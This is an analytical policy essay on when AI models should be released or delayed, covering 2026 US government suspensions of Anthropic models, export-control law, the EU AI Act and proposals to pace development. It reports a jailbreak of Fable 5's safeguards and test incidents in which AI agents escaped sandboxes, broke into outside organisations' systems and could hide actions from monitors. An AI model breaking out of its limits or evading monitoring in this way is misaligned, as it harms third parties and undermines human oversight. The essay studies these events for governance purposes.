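| A rival would cause half the harm anyway | 9.1% |
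| The developer can withdraw a dangerous model after 100 units of harm | 33% |
| There is no test, but defenders use the two months to halve the harm | 4.0% |

If releasing a dangerous model would cause 500 units of harm, but a rival would cause half of that anyway, withholding the model prevents only 250 units. This is the model's marginal harm, the amount that matters to the decision. A developer that expects a substitute soon therefore needs a stronger reason to wait, although it may be wrong about how soon.

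The ability to withdraw a model matters most, so a developer might reasonably release a model under controlled access even if it should test that model for longer before publishing the weights. Like frequent release, relying on withdrawal works only for harm that the developer would notice early.

A delay without a test can help almost as much as one with a good test, provided defenders use the time. For cyber capabilities, a reviewer should therefore consider how many patches people will install during a two-month delay, as well as what a test might find.

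Whether waiting is worthwhile can depend on how good the test is. At a 6% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 30 units, waiting for the 80% test is worth 36.9, and waiting for the 40% test is worth 26.1. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would be closer to the weaker test, since it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Withholding every flagged model is also wasteful. If the chance of danger before testing is 5%, about 70% of the flagged models would be safe, so it would usually make sense to test them again more carefully. If that chance is above 33%, the developer should withhold even a model that passes the original test.

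Nobody knows *p* for a new model, but the calculation can show when a disagreement about it would change the decision. Two people who put *p* at 10% and 30% should both want the 80% test, but at 2% and 6% they should disagree about whether to wait at all.

### Acting before there is proof

Governments often have to choose before they have good evidence for any of these inputs. An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called this an "evidence dilemma". Precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave them unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk.

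Some people think the burden of proof should fall on those who want new rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make it harder to collect any.

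One of their reasons is that companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Companies may also avoid recording dangers in the first place, because an opponent could use the documents against them in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen authors of a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. (It later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.)

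A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 28% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would have happened about 5% of the time. A developer that has released nine models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence about the tenth, especially if the tenth is much more capable.

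Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

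Critics might object that these duties would burden developers or lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the large companies have already promised to meet the most demanding ones, and that if a democracy decides to regulate further because of the information, the system is working as it should. The first answer is more convincing for paperwork than for tests that delay a release. In the example above, a two-month wait loses 10 of the 60 units even if the test finds nothing, so a mandatory test needs much the same justification as a mandatory delay.

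Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position, although Bommasani was the lead author of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised. They recommend "evidence-generating policy", which includes public disclosure, outside testing, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. Their report does not support or oppose any particular law. The two groups largely agree about gathering evidence, but that agreement does not settle how much evidence would justify holding back a model.

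In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding whether to do so. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that governments need a long time to build competent institutions. They want governments to hire experts, gather information from developers, build the capacity to test models, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers to pay most of the cost and companies to face negligible burdens.

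The worked decision supports part of this argument. At a 6% chance of danger, waiting becomes worthwhile if a government improves its test from 40% to 80%. Without that testing capacity, it would have to choose between releasing a possibly dangerous model and imposing a delay but learning too little to justify it.

However, governments can't recall weights that developers have already published, even if they build more capacity later. If the aim is to keep options open, there is a case for stricter rules on publishing the weights of the most capable models while governments build their expertise, even though Winter and Bullock want to avoid overregulation in the short term. Those rules would place more than "negligible burdens" on open-source developers.

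### What should trigger a response?

The right moment to act also depends on the type of harm. Sarma and colleagues argue that security rules should respond to demonstrated capabilities, while labour policy can respond to observed effects. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Governments therefore need access to models before release and enough expertise to test them. They should also consider whether practical obstacles, such as the laboratory work that most of the novices failed at, would stop people from using the capability.

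Job losses usually build up over years, and governments can track employment, wages and productivity during that time. A government that restricted a model because of a forecast about jobs might needlessly deprive people of its benefits. But Sarma and colleagues warn that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments should build them before they are needed. If AI automated a wide range of office work very quickly, waiting for the statistics would be too slow.

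This division supports releasing a model function by function. A developer could withhold a model's cyber capability because of a test result but still sell the model for accounting, and the government could monitor the effects on accountants.

Sarma and colleagues would use thresholds to prompt a reassessment, rather than as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, but none of those milestones changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are difficult to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean once a model crosses them.

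That flexibility is a problem when companies are competing, because a developer that can reinterpret its own threshold has a reason to decide that the threshold no longer matters. A compromise would be to make a short pause automatic and leave later decisions to judgement. If a model crossed a threshold for cyber capabilities, for example, the developer would have to wait two months while independent testers and defenders examined it.

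Testers have to be able to measure any such threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing when AI can complete several-week software projects without help. A two-week project takes a person about 80 working hours, five times the length at which METR's measurements stop being reliable.

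## What happened when governments began to decide who gets access?

Thresholds and tests affect a release only if someone has the authority to act on them. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration claimed some of that authority. Within ten weeks it had forced two models off the market, asked OpenAI to restrict a third, and written a review process that it showed to only a few companies.

### The June executive order

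On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate any model above a certain threshold a "covered frontier model".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in the section containing this framework authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

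The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. The order doesn't limit how long a model may then stay with trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer.

According to R&D World (2026), the 30-day window is down from 90 days. It also cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At that rate, a lab would have its next model ready before a 90-day review of the last one finished. A 30-day review would take up about 60% of the gap.

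The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision on which models are covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified benchmark with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers might learn from them. But the government could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and a general description of the threshold.

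Other parts of the order could make a delay more useful. One sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Another directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Slow patching was the main weakness of Project Glasswing, so this help may protect more people than the 30 days of government access.

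### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, including its own foreign employees.

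Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American hospitals and software companies.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards and make it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws.

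Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on writing the exploit could also do it, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the marginal risk from what Amazon's researchers obtained was close to zero. But Fable's safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos 5's abilities, and the government may have worried that a small gap in them was a sign of larger ones. The important question was therefore how far Amazon's technique could be extended. Anthropic said publicly that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, although it expected that someone eventually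 would. Anthropic had an obvious interest, however, in getting its product back on sale.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the official account when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked him about claims that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny them, but said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said this kind of assessment was the job of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

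The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie (2026) describes the recipients as major American companies and government agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

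By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it.

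The suspension led to a real change in the safeguards, but a narrower measure might have done the same. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8. It could have done this with every security-related request while it trained the new classifier, and people who used Fable for accounting or biology would have kept access. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old ones, it is hard to see why their failure in one narrow case justified a worldwide shutdown.

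### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress did not write for chatbots. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The regulation he cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

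Letting someone use a model also probably does not count as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself, for example by handing over source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the code or the weights. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

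The department's best reply may be that access to Fable gives away part of the technology if a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. However, the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying as a release for Fable's answers but not for object code.

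The administration might have had a different legal route if it had kept the January 2025 diffusion framework, which would have created an export category for model weights.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, but Kessler still thought it could use the power. He told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. This makes the framework less voluntary than its text suggests, because a developer that declines to take part must consider whether it will get a letter like Anthropic's.

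### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities the partners' details. *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a temporary step towards wider release "in the coming weeks". It released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

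Accounts differ slightly on whether the government was only given a list of partners or was asked to approve each one. Altman reportedly expected it to approve customers one by one. He wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an unnamed source who explained the decision to Axios. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz expected the phrase "Mythos-like" to cause confusion, because a model can reproduce one of Mythos's discoveries without being able to do everything that makes Mythos dangerous. Anthropic had just found eight models that could reproduce one.

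*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a mid-July CNBC report that the administration was now deciding who could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC's two unnamed sources said that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval for their partner lists, under a programme called Gold Eagle.

The White House said that participation was voluntary, and the June order rules out mandatory approval. On this account, developers volunteer for a review and officials help them choose early users, but the White House does not approve releases. Both accounts could be partly true. A company that had just watched the government shut down a competitor's newest models might accept every change officials suggested, even with no legal duty to do so.

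Companies that wanted access had trouble finding out how the system worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". If partners can use a model before their competitors, a place on the list may be valuable even to a company with little to do with national security. That gives companies a reason to lobby for places, which officials can hand out as favours.

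### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline. CBS News reported that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would not cover those models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a report that the White House had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from its discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.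 They included Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which led the effort. The White House still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News.

The administration has since supplemented the framework with the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September and the Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force has 120 days to report on subjects including standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts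 to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would give the government better evidence for its next decision without delaying any release.

### How much did evidence guide these decisions?

A government basing its choice on evidence would compare the model with what people could already use, explain the purpose of the delay, and set a condition for ending it. The three restrictions only partly met this standard.

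| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of restriction | 19 days | 14 days until the government allowed listed organisations back | 13 days |
| Who chose the users | Nobody had access | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval of each customer |
| Stated reason | National security, after a report of a jailbreak | The same | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
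| Evidence disclosed | Anthropic's description of Amazon's report, and its own tests | The same | OpenAI showed capabilities to the government before launch |
| What ended it | New safeguards, promises to cooperate and a review of diversion risks | The same, in two steps | General release on 9 July |

The Fable case comes closest on the first point, but only because Anthropic compared Fable with other models after the government had acted. The government had a specific report to investigate, and the new classifier directly addressed it. But on 12 June, Anthropic had no written condition for ending the suspension. The company had to negotiate an end to it, and some of its promises, such as computing power for government research, had little to do with Amazon's jailbreak.

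The GPT-5.6 preview was a better-designed delay. It began before the public had the model, so no one lost a tool they were already using, and selected partners could use the model during the wait. The delay lasted thirteen days, which is about as long as METR needs to run its existing tests. The government could have learned something useful in that time, but outsiders would need to see the results to know whether it did.

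Neither restriction lasted long enough for defenders to do much. Open-source maintainers patched the flaws found through Glasswing so slowly that two weeks would not have helped them much. The best argument for these delays is therefore that they allowed time for testing, and the lack of published results seriously weakens it.

Mowshowitz also thinks the first few weeks of a review do little harm, because developers have other work to finish and many releases feel rushed. Because reviews delay releases but not development, he expects each model to arrive a fixed amount later, without the delays adding up. He worries about reviews that take months. He put the American lead over Chinese models at about nine months, so a two-month review would leave seven. If open-weight models lag by closer to four months, as several of the 2026 estimates suggest, the same review would use up half of that gap.

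### Objections to case-by-case control

Mowshowitz objected mainly that the White House was making opaque, ad hoc and politicised decisions about who could use the best models. He worried that it would use its approval as leverage for other purposes. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, similarly complained about policy made by private letter, which can treat each company differently. Developers cannot prepare for a rule they learn about after launch, and a hospital or bank may hesitate to depend on a model that the government could switch off overnight.

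The administration's defenders can reply that it had to act without waiting for Congress, which had passed no law for this situation. A capability that appears suddenly may not leave time for one. Mowshowitz himself was glad that the government had begun to act, and he took its request to OpenAI as a sign that it was not simply persecuting Anthropic. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

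This reply is more convincing for June than for later months. An official who learns of a possible jailbreak three days after a launch may have to act first and explain afterwards. By August the administration had a finished procedure, and no emergency prevented it from publishing at least the parts that would not help attackers. Both companies it restricted wanted a more predictable process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a transparent and fair way to do it.

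Anthropic has also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which would make some decisions more predictable. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion. A company should not grade its own failures, but a government tester could use the scale and publish the score without describing the technique.

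Secrecy also helps the companies that have seen the rules. They can design a model and its safeguards to pass review and know how much time to allow for it, while a start-up has to guess. The exemption for lower-cost open models should reduce this disadvantage, since many small developers would not need a review. But developers that haven't read the exemption can't rely on it, particularly if they don't know what "lower-cost" means.

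The exemption also has a security problem. In June, R&D World described cheap open-weight models as below the order's threshold "for now". GLM-5.3 has since shown how quickly that can change, although its Chinese developer was never likely to volunteer for an American review. If an American company released a similar model at a low price, the framework might exempt it even though nobody could undo the release, while reviewing hosted models that their developers can withdraw at any time. An exemption based on tested capability would avoid this.

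Foreign users had the least protection. The June letter barred allied governments and companies as completely as hostile ones, and Axios reported that losing the models weakened allies' cyber defences. Even after Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. OpenAI raised the same concern about its own partners abroad.

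Caution about foreign access is reasonable, because the more countries have access, the easier it is for a hostile intelligence service to borrow or steal an account, and American officials have less power to investigate abroad. But Americans also run software that foreigners maintain. Giving the model to a volunteer in Germany who maintains a widely used program could protect more American computers than giving it to another American bank. A list based on what each organisation maintains, with identity checks for everyone on it, would serve the government's aim better than one based on nationality.

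### The federal testing centre

Any of these systems needs a tester that does not benefit from a particular result. CAISI, within the Commerce Department, was supposed to be that tester. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

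In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the AI testing centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

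Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An administration that wanted to punish a company could also look for a reason to call its model dangerous. Under the June order, the NSA consults the National Cyber Director, among other officials, about which models to cover. If the testers also report to him, he influences both the evidence and the decision.

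Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. With $10 million and no permanent director, the centre may not be very effective even if it is independent, and developers might take its requests more seriously if they came from the White House. But the White House could provide these benefits without controlling what the centre publishes.

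Publishing its research would be the best evidence that the centre was still independent. The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped doing so, and that Congress began asking about this in August. Some of its work has still reached the public, because Fasano and colleagues quoted its assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in late September. But the findings that mattered most to the June decisions concerned American models.

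Private testers can't fully replace the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but an AI company can limit an evaluator's access or stop working with it. Logan Koepke of the technology non-profit Upturn asks what government testing is for if the largest companies also set up their own evaluations. One answer is that a government tester could check the private results and publish unwelcome findings without losing a contract.

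### Europe's published powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

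A developer can read about these powers before it launches a model, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic much less notice and recourse. The law also covers every developer that sells in the EU, so the Commission does not have to rely on voluntary cooperation or export rules.

The American benchmark may still be better at identifying dangerous models, because the NSA tests cyber skills directly, however a model acquired them. The AI Act presumes that a model has the most serious kind of risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. That threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures the size of the training run instead of what the model can do, and it will catch fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but it has to identify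 them first.

Formal procedures also take time. An evaluation, a request for changes and the developer's response could easily take longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. The Commission could ask for voluntary restrictions on a model hosted on the developer's own servers while it investigated, but if the model's weights were open, the damage might be done before the Commission reached a decision.

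It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers in their first few months, so there is no European case to compare with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Its authority also ends at the EU's borders. The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, but if the US government cuts off European users again, it cannot use the AI Act to make the developer restore their access.

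## Can the pace of development itself be set, and by whom?

A government that controls release can keep a model from the public, but the developer can still use it internally and train stronger ones. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still training and testing their models.

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got round the limits on their internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

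Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and got into the systems of real organisations.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model with strong cyber skills could do harm. Criminals could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised actions on its own. Controlling release helps limit misuse. But unauthorised actions can begin as soon as a developer gives a partly trained model access to tools, so the developer needs safeguards ready by then. Slowing development is one way to gain time to build them.

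### What companies did alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August and September 2026 without any law requiring it.

| Company and month | What came before | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident and signs that its Astra model had dangerous cyber skills | One kind of training for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
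| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned run of that training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside cyber tests and its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The model's public release, planned for October | Shelved |

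The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and improves through feedback. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had already stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored this access one workload at a time. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research and had paused no customer products.

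OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. The new monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If they cannot rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, so making development safer requires ongoing computing power as well as a one-off delay.

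OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own models and decided when training could restart.

The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the work after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, quoting OpenAI, that the agents escaped from sandboxes (closed-off environments for running untrusted code), moved between systems and reached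 the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

An 11-day pause was therefore long enough to find serious problems, but it could not show that none remained. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

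Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision was release control, not development pacing.

These pauses show that a company can stop training at short notice and restart within weeks. Their commercial costs were modest compared with those of the restraint many advocates want, which might last years. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard, but such a promise is hardest to keep when a rival is close behind. In Gan's model, restraint by one of three labs achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

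### Proposals for a shared pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The letter does not specify when development should be slowed or how much slowing would be enough.

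Amodei went further in September and wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of frontier models. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and promised evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction but said the details needed work.

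Evaluators with that much access could reveal dangers in a model months before its release, but they would not have the power to stop training. Stopping it depends on companies accepting limits that their rivals might break.

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed plan for the United States, with four options that it would mostly introduce in order of difficulty:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. They could still prepare data for later training, and human researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run.
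- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, a tenth of the share that Gan assumes for racing labs.
- **A limit on AI researchers.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's planned work, and the government would forbid work above a set level.

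Dividing computing power between safety and capability research is hard to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish most of the code and results from their safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. But too much disclosure could discourage companies from studying their newest models, whose designs they want to keep secret. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

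The nine-month rule is a much stronger version of Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. The rule would probably let customers use a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, reversing the usual gap between what companies have and what they sell. It would also slow progress most if AI greatly sped up research, so anyone who doubts that speedup has less reason to object.

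The risk cap would require each company to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its next steps are safe enough. Assessors would have the same access as employees and would judge risks in advance, since nobody can learn from a catastrophe that ends human control. If a company's model were found trying to shape its successor's goals, the company could meet the cap by withdrawing that model without slowing its other work. The cap would also reward companies for agreeing to use safer but less efficient methods.

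The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests an average cap of about 1% a month on each company's risk of causing an AI takeover, which it links to an overall 40% chance of takeover with three companies. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30. A monthly cap therefore does not limit the total risk unless the regulator also lowers the cap or limits how long the dangerous period lasts. The project calls 1% enormously high and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

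The cap also depends on assessors whose estimates nobody can check against past catastrophes. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, which is a considerable advantage after the abrupt suspension of Anthropic's models in June.

### Naming the person who can stop

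Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop the training or use of a system, who outside can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds new systems faster than people can review them. They do not propose a limit on the pace of development. A satisfactory answer to these questions would include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stopping procedure that someone has used or tested under independent observation.

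Under one proposal, companies would record who challenged an important decision before anyone acted on it, and whether the challenge changed anything. A supervisor would see the full record, and the public would see a summary. Junior staff could object without damaging their careers because their names would stay private. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. If building times fell while checking times did not, outsiders could see the problem before an accident.

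OpenAI's August statement meets part of this standard. It gives dates and response times, and the company did stop training. But it assigns the decision to "safety, security, and research teams" rather than to a person who must answer for it, and OpenAI itself judged whether the repairs were good enough.

A company could start publishing these answers without waiting for its rivals, because they reveal little about its technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as the first step, followed by contracts that let an outsider stop a project, and then by law. They studied fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and financial audits, and found that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party. This supports starting small, but it doesn't show that the later steps will follow in time. They also relay an estimate that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517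 billion in eleven months. A named executive would still have to say no while investors expected a return on that money.

### The case against slowing down now

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the claims behind the employees' letter and found good evidence that AI companies are automating more of their research. In one open-ended safety project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

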